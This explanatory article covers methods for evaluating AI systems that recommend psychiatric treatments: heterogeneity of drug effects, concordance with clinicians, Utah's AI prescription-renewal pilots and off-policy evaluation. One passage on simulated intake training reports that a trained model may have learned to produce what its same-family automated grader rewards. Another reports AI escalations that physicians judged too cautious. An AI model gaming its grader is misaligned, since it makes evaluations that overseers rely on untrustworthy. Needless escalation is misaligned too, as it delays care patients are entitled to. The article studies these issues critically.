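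*Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* also uses whole distributions, and reports heterogeneity in a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine but none in three trials of antipsychotics. The venlafaxine result had a p-value of 0.034, which is weak evidence when the same method was tried on several trials. But the pattern resembles the one in the pooled data. Some patients did very well in both arms, some did badly in both, and the drug made a difference only to those in between.

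A repeated crossover trial could answer the question more directly. Each patient would alternate between drug and placebo at least twice, so researchers could see whether the same people benefit each time. Munkholm and colleagues explain that one alternation isn't enough, because symptoms fluctuate and a single improvement on the drug may be chance. The design suits depression poorly, because four eight-week periods take more than seven months and a patient who recovers in the first has no symptoms left for the drug to improve in the other three.

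### Choosing between drugs

All these results compare a drug with placebo, but a doctor using an AI system usually wants to know which drug to prescribe. Suppose half of all patients gain four points on drug A and nothing on drug B, and the other half the reverse. Each drug has an average effect of two points and a t of 2, so with an SD of 8 and r at 0, each would show a ratio of 1.03 against placebo. In a trial of A against B, both groups would have the same average and the same spread. Perfect matching would give every patient four points, twice the average gain from giving everyone the same drug.

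It is also possible that the same people benefit from every antidepressant. Then t could be large and the choice of drug would hardly matter. What counts for choosing is the spread of the difference between a patient's two effects:

√(t_A² + t_B² − 2c × t_A × t_B)

Here c is the correlation between the effects of A and B. If both drugs have a t of 2, the spread is 2.8 points when c is 0 and 0.9 points when c is 0.9. Comparisons with placebo provide no information about c.

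Comparing the outcome variances of two active drugs doesn't reveal c either. *Heterogeneity and efficacy of antipsychotic treatment for schizophrenia* compared clozapine with other antipsychotics this way and found a ratio of 0.98 (0.90–1.06) across 11 studies of patients who did not meet strict criteria for treatment resistance. Even if the ratio were exactly 1, clozapine could still suit some patients and the other drugs suit different ones.

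Kessler and Luedtke accept that the variance studies are negative but see limited practical value in the result. In the editorial that Physician's Weekly quotes, they call for studies large enough to detect differences in effect between kinds of patient, with biomarkers and individual symptoms as predictors. With an SD of 8, you need about 2,000 patients to detect that the effect is two points larger in one half of the patients than in the other, four times as many as you need to detect an average effect of two points.

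In the lecture slides *Pragmatic Precision Psychiatry*, Kessler (2021) gives further reasons why existing trials haven't produced good treatment rules. Each predictor is too weak to be useful by itself, and combining many of them takes more patients than any one trial has. Pooling trials is difficult because they rarely record the same predictors. Antidepressant trials also compare different pairs of drugs, so *Integrative learning of individualized treatment rules from multiple studies* (2026) proposes a way to learn a single rule from trials that share one comparison treatment but differ in the others.

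Kessler and Luedtke would instead develop rules from large observational samples and then test them in smaller pragmatic trials, which take place in ordinary care. They consider this more practical for depression because there are so many treatments to compare. Their paper, also called *Pragmatic Precision Psychiatry*, describes repeating the two steps to refine the rules. Confounding in the observational data could lead researchers to test a wrong rule. The trial should reveal the mistake, but only if it has enough patients.

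### A ceiling on the gain

A rough calculation shows how much matching could achieve. Assume there are K drugs with the same average effect, and that each patient's effects on them vary independently around that average, in a bell curve with standard deviation t. A system that picks the drug with the highest predicted effect will then beat random choice by

gain = accuracy × t × E[max of K standard normals]

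Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true effects, so 1 is perfect knowledge and 0 is guessing. The last term is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It's 0.56 for two drugs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With an accuracy of 0.3, a t of 2 and ten drugs, the gain is 0.3 × 2 × 1.54, or about 0.9 HAM-D points.

| Number of drugs | Gain with accuracy 0.3 | Gain with perfect accuracy |
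|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

A gain of 0.9 points would be hard to notice in one patient, but it's nearly half of what the average antidepressant adds to placebo. That would be a good result for cheap software. The gain is proportional to t, so it would double if t were 4. With a correlation of −0.25, t could be that large without being detected.

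Several of the assumptions are generous, however. If the effects of different drugs on the same patient have a correlation of c, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it from 0.9 points to about 0.65. Doctors don't choose at random, and any skill they already have reduces the gain. They also follow only some of the advice. If the system changes a third of prescriptions, the gain falls from 0.9 points to 0.3, and a trial would need more than 10,000 patients per group to detect it.

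The formula also assumes that no drug is better than the others on average. If one is, giving it to everyone beats choosing at random, even though this involves no matching. A model that mostly recommends one drug, as the AID-ME depression model does with escitalopram, should therefore have to beat the rule "escitalopram for everyone".

### Whether models work on new patients

An accuracy of 0.3 is an assumption, and few studies have tested models in a way that could support it. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review, covers 19 studies. Seven of them tested their models on independent data or at other sites, and one of those seven tested its model for only a single drug.

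Chekroud et al. (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, showed that testing a model within a single trial can be misleading. They used data from five trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in total. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), the trials had nearly the same procedures and outcome measures but different kinds of patients. One enrolled older adults, for example, and another young adults in their first episode of psychosis. An algorithm searched more than 200 variables for patterns that predicted response or remission after four weeks.

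The models were 66% to 77% accurate within the trial that supplied their training data. When the team applied each model to the other four trials, accuracy never rose above 50%, no better than chance, whichever definition of response or remission they used. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth gave about 54%. Chekroud attributes this to the models learning quirks of small datasets.

Newer studies have had more success. *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression* (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) used two trials with a total of 363 patients. The American trial, EMBARC, compared sertraline with placebo and later moved placebo non-responders to sertraline. Everyone in the Canadian trial, CANBIND-1, took escitalopram. The team trained models on one trial and tested them on the other. They measured performance by AUC,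 the chance that a model ranks a random responder above a random non-responder, which is 0.5 for a model that is guessing.

A model using age, sex, employment, body mass index, symptom severity and loss of pleasure scored 0.58 or 0.59 when trained on one trial and tested on the other. Adding brain-scan data on the connections of the dorsal anterior cingulate, a brain region, raised this to between 0.62 and 0.67. Models that used the change in symptoms by week two instead of brain scans scored higher still, at 0.66 to 0.73, but that information isn't available when doctors choose the first drug.

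*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) trained models separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The models predicted remission at three months with balanced accuracies of 63.5% and 65.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for patients who remit and the accuracy for those who don't, so 50% is chance.

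These results show that psychiatric prediction models can carry over to new trials, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Chekroud's study. But Coutts and colleagues' models were much worse at predicting improvement than final severity. The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.40 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, but only 0.14 to 0.20 for percentage change in symptoms. Final severity is easier to predict because people who start out more ill tend to finish more ill. Zhukovsky and colleagues did better on change in depression severity, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.39. Those figures should not go into the ceiling formula, though, because they are for predicting how much patients improved, not how much the drug helped them.

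### Prediction of recovery and prediction of benefit

Zhukovsky and colleagues trained a clinical model on escitalopram patients and tested it on patients in the EMBARC trial. Its AUC was 0.58 for patients on sertraline and 0.63 for patients on placebo. With week-two symptoms included, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.71. A model that works just as well for patients on placebo probably predicts only prognosis, which doesn't help a doctor choose between drugs.

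The brain-scan model looked a little more specific to the drugs, scoring 0.62 on sertraline and 0.57 on placebo. But each group had only about 110 patients, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* reports a clearer contrast. Its model had a balanced accuracy of 60.0% in ketamine patients from other sites and 41.1%, no better than chance, in patients given a saline placebo. Testing the model on placebo patients is the right check, and the result suggests that the model picks up something about ketamine, but it doesn't show whether those patients would have done better on ketamine than on another antidepressant.

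To test predictions of benefit, researchers need a trial that randomised patients between the treatments in question. They can then compare the predicted benefits with the differences in outcome between groups, which the Qini curve does by ranking patients. In the invented example from the first section, recently ill patients had remission rates of 60% on drug A and 50% on drug B, while those with long-standing illness had rates of 20% and 30%. If a trial puts 100 patients of each kind on each drug, the analyst ranks all 400 by the predicted advantage of A over B, then goes down the list and keeps a running count of how many more remissions there have been on A than on B.

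A good model ranks the recently ill patients first. After them the count is 60 − 50 = +10, and the long-standing patients then bring it back to 0. If a model reverses this ranking, like the clinic that reserved A for patients with a poor outlook, the count falls to −10 before returning to 0. With random ranking, it stays near 0 throughout. The area between a model's curve and the random line measures how well the model sorts patients by benefit. It distinguishes the good rule from the harmful one, which forecasting accuracy could not do. If the two arms differ in size, the analyst rescales one first.

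The c-for-benefit applies the idea behind AUC to pairs of patients. The analyst matches each patient on A with a patient on B who has a similar predicted benefit. A pair's observed benefit is +1 if only the patient on A remits, −1 if only the patient on B does, and 0 otherwise. The analyst then compares the pairs with each other, leaving out ties. The c-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the higher predicted benefit also has the higher observed benefit, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

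Even a good model can score low on this measure. In the invented trial, a model that predicted the true benefit in both groups exactly would put a recently ill pair and a pair with long-standing illness in the right order only 63% of the time. This is because each pair consists of two different people, and most of the difference between their outcomes has nothing to do with the drugs. The score also depends on how the analyst matches the pairs. Both the Qini curve and the c-for-benefit depend only on ranking, so a model can score well while predicting ten times the true benefit.

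Models that match patients to treatments can exaggerate how much patients would gain. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) compares two ways of building these models. Risk modelling groups patients by their expected outcome and compares the treatments within each group, while effect modelling directly estimates how each characteristic changes the benefit. The paper cites earlier work in which effect models overestimated the differences in benefit between patients and tended to recommend treatment for the wrong people.

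To check whether a model predicts the size of benefits accurately, analysts group patients by predicted benefit and compare each group's prediction with the observed difference between treatments. This requires many patients whose data were not used to train the model. In a trial of 1,000 patients split into fifths, each fifth has about 100 patients per treatment. With response rates near 50%, the observed difference in each fifth is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, which is more than the 10-point average difference between antidepressants and placebo.

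## Checking advice against clinicians, guidelines and written cases

Testing whether a model predicts benefit requires a randomised trial, while comparing its advice with a psychiatrist's can take an afternoon. Most evaluations of treatment advice use the quicker method. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 studies of language models that involved treatment planning or recommendation, and 702 (88.9%) used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer.

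An expert panel reads cases and either grades the AI's advice or writes its own advice for comparison. In a guideline check, a coder decides whether each recommendation falls within a published guideline. Vignettes are short written cases, which give every model the same information and let researchers change one detail at a time. Simulated patients, played by people or other AI systems, answer the AI's questions, so it has to find out what it needs to know before giving advice. In a review of live decisions, a clinician approves or overrules the AI's recommendations for real patients.

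### What agreement can establish

Many of these checks report concordance, the share of cases in which the AI and a clinician choose the same action. Concordance limits how far the two can differ in policy value, because patients who would get the same treatment either way contribute nothing to the difference:

V(AI) − V(clinicians) = (1 − c) × D

Here c is the concordance, and D is the average difference in outcome between the AI's choice and the clinician's in the cases where they disagree. If c is 98% and the outcome is remission, the remission rates under the AI's choices and the clinicians' can differ by at most two percentage points. If the AI's choice raises the chance of remission by ten percentage points in every disagreement, the remission rate across all patients rises by 0.2 points. Near-perfect agreement therefore means that the AI can't be much better or much worse than the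 clinicians on average.

An AI that agrees with psychiatrists in 60% of cases could be making far better or far worse recommendations than they do. Psychiatrists also disagree with each other, so the 60% figure means little without knowing how often two psychiatrists choose the same treatment for the same case.

Raw agreement is also misleading when one rating is much more common than the other. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of 41 language models on 19 written cases, pairs of human coders judged whether each answer told the user to consult a professional. They agreed on 77% of answers. But most answers contained that advice, so two coders who ticked "yes" almost every time would have agreed about as often. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

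### Written cases without an answer key

The November 2026 audit has no answer key, because experts disagree about many of the treatments it covers. It compares what the models recommend with how they rate the same treatments. In the free-response arm, the models answered five questions about each case. One was open ("What would you recommend for this patient?"), and the others were about medications, therapies, procedures and apps. In the rating arm, 29 of the models scored every item on fixed lists, which included 139 medications and 69 psychotherapies. Scores ranged from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice).

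Models mostly recommended what they rated well. In answer to the open question, only 8 of the 239 commonly recommended options had an average rating below zero. When the question named a type of treatment, 136 of 777 did. Many of these were reasonable second choices that the rating arm had scored as if they were first choices. For example, models often mentioned two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of 293 such answers presented them as additions to another treatment or as options after a partial response.

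The answers changed more with the person asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. Yet the 20 models that rated the drug but never raised it with patients gave it an average of +2.0 in the clinician's version of the case and +2.2 in the patient's. Part of the gap in recommendations may come from the wording, since the clinician's version named the diagnosis for all 17 disorders and the patient's version for only seven.

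Researchers can rerun an audit like this whenever a new model appears, and it finds inconsistencies that would be hard to notice one conversation at a time. But a model that recommended the wrong drug in every answer and rated it +3 would look consistent. The cases are also tidier than real consultations, where the patient may not mention the symptom that rules a drug out.

### Simulated patients

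Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, tested whether an AI can obtain that information. They trained a small Google model on thousands of simulated psychiatric interviews and compared it with the untrained version. For each of 60 scenarios, a psychiatrist played the same patient twice, once with each version, and held back important facts until the AI had built rapport or asked the right question. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them.

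The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 46.7% of its interviews, compared with 26.7% for the untrained version. It recommended something inappropriate in 11.7%, compared with 20.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, so nobody knows how often a second would have given the same grade. No human clinician took the test, so there is no way to tell whether 46.7% is poor or close to what a psychiatrist would score under the same rules.

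Simulation is much cheaper if AI systems play the patients and do the grading, and the team tested that too. On the same 60 scenarios, the fully automated version gave a standardised improvement of 2.11, about three times the 0.71 from psychiatrists' grades. It also failed to identify the cases in which training had helped, since the scenario-by-scenario correlation between its improvements and the psychiatrists' was only 0.09.

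Some of the discrepancy came from the automated grader. When it graded the same transcripts as the psychiatrists, it picked the same winner in 68.3% of pairs. Chance would have given 72.2%, because both favoured the trained version most of the time. The grader came from the same model family that had scored the training interviews, so the trained model may have learned to produce what that family rewards. A grader from another company still found an improvement on a larger set of simulated interviews, but the improvement was about 40% smaller.

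A simulated patient also never takes the treatment. The interview ends when the AI submits its plan, and a grader then scores the plan on whether it looks right.

### Opinion as ground truth

Kaul and Khurshid object to this whole way of testing, arguing that medical AI treats opinion as ground truth and so can't show that a system has learned anything clinicians don't already know. Their clearest example is HealthBench, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria written by clinicians. The HealthBench paper reports that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another.

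The only labels for 5,105 judgments of whether an answer was factually accurate came from GPT-4.1 and two clinicians. All three agreed on 66.2%. Assuming they were right where they agreed, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong on all the rest, to 100%, if it was right on all the rest. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88% in the first case and about 79% in the second. The agreement data are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether GPT-4.1 or the clinicians were more accurate.

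Clinicians' answers may also reflect less than their full experience. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in a later version of HealthBench to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual practice, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures are surely bad practice, but others are probably doctors adapting to the individual patient. A panel that grades strictly by guidelines would mark those adaptations as errors.

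In one of their cases, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, which had made her legs swell. She was also taking furosemide for the swelling, and it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, advised more furosemide. This followed the heart failure guideline but did not account for the diltiazem causing the swelling.

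They propose testing systems on what happened to real patients, preferably by having the systems predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, they would use estimates from patient records that the system has not seen. A language model may have read an old trial's published results, so evaluators need to take care to distinguish understanding from memory.

Expert checks catch gross errors. In 256 simulated cases that Schmidgall and colleagues designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training reduced the share of cases with a contraindicated treatment from 6.2% to 0.8%. Nobody should run a randomised trial to find out whether a drug is dangerous when combined with a patient's existing drugs. Evaluators can reject a system within a day if it fails such a check, before it reaches a patient.

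Another reply is that expert advice reflects trial evidence. A guideline summarises trials with thousands of patients, so a system that follows it recommends treatments that work on average. Kaul and Khurshid concede that randomised trials have dropouts, broken blinding and narrow entry criteria, and measure average effects rather than individual ones.

This second reply works for broad choices, such as whether to offer an antidepressant at all to a patient with severe depression. It is much weaker for the choice between escitalopram and sertraline. If a guideline accepts both as first treatments, either choice agrees with it, even one made at random. A company that sells better matching of patients to drugs claims to know something the guideline doesn't contain, so agreement with the guideline can't support that claim.

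### Utah's test of psychiatric renewals

Utah has used concordance as a condition for letting an AI act alone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular licensing rules for a company, 12 months at a time. In April 2026, PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reported that the psychiatry company Legion Health had permission to let its AI renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

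Under terms published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may only renew existing prescriptions for maintenance drugs such as antidepressants. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or other controlled substances. Patients go to a clinician if they show signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if they ask to see one. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the AI has decided, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly.

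Requiring more than 98% agreement on 250 decisions allows at most four disagreements. This first stage is a good screen for an AI that physicians often overrule. If physicians would disagree with 4% of its decisions in the long run, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If they would disagree with 2%, the chance is 44%. The second stage allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 and would stop nearly all systems with a 2% disagreement rate.

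Harm is harder to exclude. If no patient among the first 250 comes to harm, the highest rate of harm that remains plausible is the p that solves

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05

which is about 1.2%, or one patient in 84. At any higher rate, 250 harmless cases in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. In those 250 cases, moreover, a physician stands between the AI and the pharmacy, so a clean record belongs to the AI and the physician together. Harm data on the AI alone begin with the next 1,000 requests, and a clean record there would still allow a rate of 0.3%. All this assumes that somebody notices the harm. A patient whose depression slowly returns on a renewed drug may not appear in anyone's figures for months.

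The reviewer's information matters as much as the number of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, patients answer a few targeted questions about how they are doing. If the AI doesn't ask about a new medicine and the reviewer sees only the AI's record of the conversation, both will approve the renewal and the case will count as agreement. Such omissions are common in simulation, and even the trained model in Schmidgall and colleagues' study missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of its simulated interviews.

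A program may also score high with very little skill. If physicians would approve 99% of the requests that get past the exclusions, a program that approved every one of them would have an 89% chance of passing the first stage. Safety would then depend on the exclusions, which may be sensible design, but the agreement rate would measure the exclusions rather than the AI's judgment.

The test also can't show that the AI decides better than a clinician, because when clinicians are the standard, any improvement on their decisions counts as an error. Suppose doctors routinely renew an antidepressant for patients who have barely improved on it, and these renewals make up 3% of requests. If the state counted those cases as disagreements, a program that questioned every such renewal would agree with the doctors 97% of the time and fail, while one that copied the doctors' habit would score 100%.

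Utah's main argument for the pilot, though, is about access to care, and it doesn't depend on the AI making better decisions than doctors. The state says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. An AI that is only as good as a doctor could help a lot if a patient would otherwise run out of sertraline and go without treatment. Showing this benefit would require comparing missed doses and relapses between patients with and without the service, because agreement with a reviewing doctor measures neither.

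### Published results and the move to new prescriptions

Utah has published results from an older pilot run by Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, some of them psychiatric. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the remaining escalations too cautious.

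If these percentages cover every case, overall agreement was about 85%. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the physicians about 74% of the time, so the AI was clearly useful, but less so than "91%" suggests. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had earlier cited agreement of more than 99%. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* gives 99.2% for 500 patient encounters, but for treatment plans rather than prescription renewals.

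Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a second figure of 97% for the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case, and the 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either of them approved it. This procedure can only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

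Utah's early reports contained no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after launch, states that the disagreements examined by then carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. It also states that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit.

The American College of Physicians wrote in a joint letter that concordance rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Agreement rates would not include the loss of those check-ups.

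Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, which is little more than one per drug. The state has since tightened this rule, and each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement because good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence that Doctronic handles antidepressants well.

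*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state went beyond renewals and approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The AI may diagnose mild cases in adults and prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move to review after the fact, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops", the rules that force a handover to a human.

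The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's even though the task is harder. That may be reasonable, because two good doctors are more likely to disagree about which cream to start than about whether to continue a drug. Utah has two reviewers per case, so it could measure how often they disagree and judge the threshold against that rate. Legion's terms don't allow this comparison because they don't call for a second reviewer.

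### Fewer errors without a clear change in outcomes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, checked the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

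Patients' own reports of how they were doing showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. The fall in errors is still valuable, and it is better evidence than concordance because it concerns the care clinicians gave with the AI's help. But the raters relied on visit records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to fill gaps in those records, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care.

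Even if the errors were real, their effect on recovery could be too small to detect. Suppose clinicians make treatment errors in 30% of visits, a 13% reduction brings that down to about 26%, and each error lowers the patient's chance of recovery by five percentage points. The recovery rate would then rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. If 95% of patients recover anyway, a study would need about 186,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

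## Estimating results from past patient records

Many clinics hold years of records showing what doctors prescribed and how patients did afterwards. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have done under a different policy, such as following an AI's recommendations. Unlike a comparison with experts, the estimate is based on real outcomes, and no patient has to take untested advice.

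Each record shows the outcome of only one course of treatment. Analysts have four common ways to work around this limitation, all of which assume that the records contain every reason for choosing a treatment that also affects the outcome. The methods have many difficulties even when this assumption holds.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a clinic has treated 100 patients with mild depression and 100 with severe depression, and wants to know how many would remit if everyone took sertraline. Sixty of the mild patients took it, and 36 remitted. Twenty of the severe patients took it, and 4 remitted. Overall, 40 of the 80 patients who took sertraline remitted, but this 50% rate is too high an estimate for the whole clinic because doctors mostly gave sertraline to milder cases. If everyone took it, 60% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones would remit, which is 40% overall.

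Importance sampling corrects the figure by counting each patient on sertraline more than once, to represent similar patients who took something else. A mild patient had a 0.6 chance of getting sertraline, so each mild patient who took it counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. A severe patient had a 0.2 chance, so each one who took it counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted number of remissions is 36 × 1.67 + 4 × 5 = 80 out of 200, which is the correct 40%.

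When treatment lasts several visits, each visit has its own ratio, and the analyst multiplies them. The product is the patient's importance weight:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

Here s is the patient's recorded state at a visit and a is the treatment the doctor chose. The new policy would choose that treatment with probability π(a|s), and clinicians would choose it with probability b(a|s). If G is a patient's outcome and n is the number of patients, the estimated policy value is

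V_IS = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

Multiplying across visits causes most of the problems. Suppose 10,000 patients each had five visits, the new policy always recommends the same drug, and clinicians chose that drug with probability 0.3 at each visit. A patient's weight drops to zero the first time they get a different drug, and it stays at zero for all later visits.

| Visit | Records that still follow the policy | Weight of each |
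|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 900 | 11 |
| 3 | 270 | 37 |
| 4 | 81 | 123 |
| 5 | 24 | 412 |

Only 0.3⁵ of the records, or about 24 in 10,000, follow the policy throughout, so each of these records gets a weight of 1/0.3⁵, or about 412. If 12 of those 24 patients remit, the estimated remission rate is 12 × 412 / 10,000, or about 49%.

Importance sampling needs accurate probabilities for the clinicians' choices. With them, it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average over many sets of records, and it needs no model of how patients respond to treatment. But its variance is very high. If the true remission rate is 50%, the estimate in this example is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way. With only 1,000 records, there is a 9% chance that none follows the policy, which would make the estimate zero. If four records follow it and three of those patients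 remit, the estimated remission rate is 123%.

Errors in the choice probabilities multiply as well. A new AI system can log the probabilities behind its own choices, but analysts usually have to estimate clinicians' probabilities from the records. If they estimate the 0.3 as 0.25, every weight in the example is 2.5 times too large, and so is the final estimate.

### Weighted importance sampling

A small change to the formula prevents impossible results. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

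V_WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the five-visit example, this is the remission rate among the patients who followed the policy throughout, so three remissions in four patients give 75% instead of 123%. An error that inflates every weight by the same factor cancels out, but the choice probabilities must still be right relative to one another.

Dividing by the total weight introduces some bias in small samples. If a single patient holds nearly all the weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is close to that patient's outcome. The bias shrinks as records accumulate. Dividing also reduces the variance, but it is still large. With 24 patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations, the remission rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

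### Overlap and effective sample size

The effective sample size converts a set of weights into a number of equally weighted patients:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, 24 patients have the same weight and the rest have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size is 24. Unequal weights would reduce it further. If one patient has a weight of 100 and nine others have a weight of 1, the ten carry about as much information as 1.2 patients. A trial needs 250 patients per group to detect an antidepressant's two-point advantage over placebo. The clinic would need about 103,000 records to reach an effective sample size of 250.

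A policy closer to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If clinicians chose the drug with probability 0.8 at each visit, about 3,300 of the 10,000 records would follow the policy throughout. But such a policy has less room to improve on what clinicians already do.

Overlap means that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients each treatment the new policy recommends. The example satisfies this condition because 0.3 is more than zero, but it still leaves only 24 useful records. If doctors never gave the drug to patients with a certain heart condition, overlap would fail for those patients, and we could not estimate how they would do on it from any number of records. If these patients made up 10% of the population, the remission rate under the policy could lie anywhere in a ten-point range.

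*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand and colleagues, 2026) checks overlap at each decision with two figures. The match count is the number of patients whose treatment has matched the policy at every decision so far, including the current one. The coverage rate is that count divided by the number of patients who had matched at every earlier decision. In the five-visit example, coverage stays at 30% even though the match count falls from 3,000 at the first visit to 24 at the fifth.

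Totals can also hide a shortage of records for one kind of patient, so Simha and colleagues repeat the check for each recommended action. In their example, a policy keeps patients in intensive care longer than doctors do, so few patients in the records stay long enough to meet its discharge conditions. Similarly, if doctors always change a failing antidepressant by week six, their records contain no results from waiting until week twelve.

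### Fitted Q-evaluation

Of the 10,000 patients in the example, about 3,000 took the drug at any given visit, even though only 24 took it at all five. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses the records of all 3,000 at each visit by modelling what happens from one visit to the next. It estimates Q(s, a), the average final outcome for a patient in state s who gets treatment a now and the treatments the policy chooses at every later visit.

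The analyst starts with the fifth and last visit. Suppose patients who are nearly well at that point have a 70% chance of remission if they take the drug, and those who are still ill have a 30% chance. Of the patients who took the drug at the fourth visit, 60% were nearly well by the fifth. If they all continued the drug, 54% would therefore be expected to reach remission (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%). The analyst repeats this calculation for each earlier visit, back to the first, to estimate the remission rate under the whole policy.

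In practice a regression or neural network learns Q by fitting each recorded step to the target

r + Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where r is any outcome that arrives at this step, s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the possible next treatments a′. This resembles Q-learning, except that the next treatment is the one the policy would choose rather than the one that looks best. The policy value is then the average prediction at the first visit:

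V_FQE = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a)

FQE doesn't need the clinicians' choice probabilities, and it has low variance because it never multiplies weights. It does need a good model of outcomes and a recorded state that includes everything in the patient's history that is relevant to future outcomes. If the state leaves out how long the patient has been taking the drug, the model will group patients in their first week, who often have side effects and no benefit yet, with those in their third month.

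An error like that biases the estimate, and more records of the same kind won't remove the bias. Where clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment, the model extrapolates from other patients, often without showing the added uncertainty in the result. A narrow interval around an FQE estimate is therefore much less reassuring than one from a trial.

Simha and colleagues use the g-formula, a closely related method. It models how patients' conditions change over time, then simulates a population under the new policy and counts the outcomes. Its estimates depend on these models in much the same way.

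### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from the FQE result and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V_DR = V_FQE + sum over visits of the weighted average of [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

V(s′) is the model's prediction for the next state if the policy chooses the treatment there. The bracketed term measures how much better or worse a patient did at one step than the model predicted. The correction comes from patients who have followed the policy up to that visit, weighted by their importance weights until then.

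Suppose FQE estimates a 55% remission rate in the five-visit example, and its predictions are accurate for the first four visits. For the last visit, it predicts that 58% of the 24 remaining patients will remit, but only 50% do. The correction is −8 points, so the doubly robust estimate is 47%.

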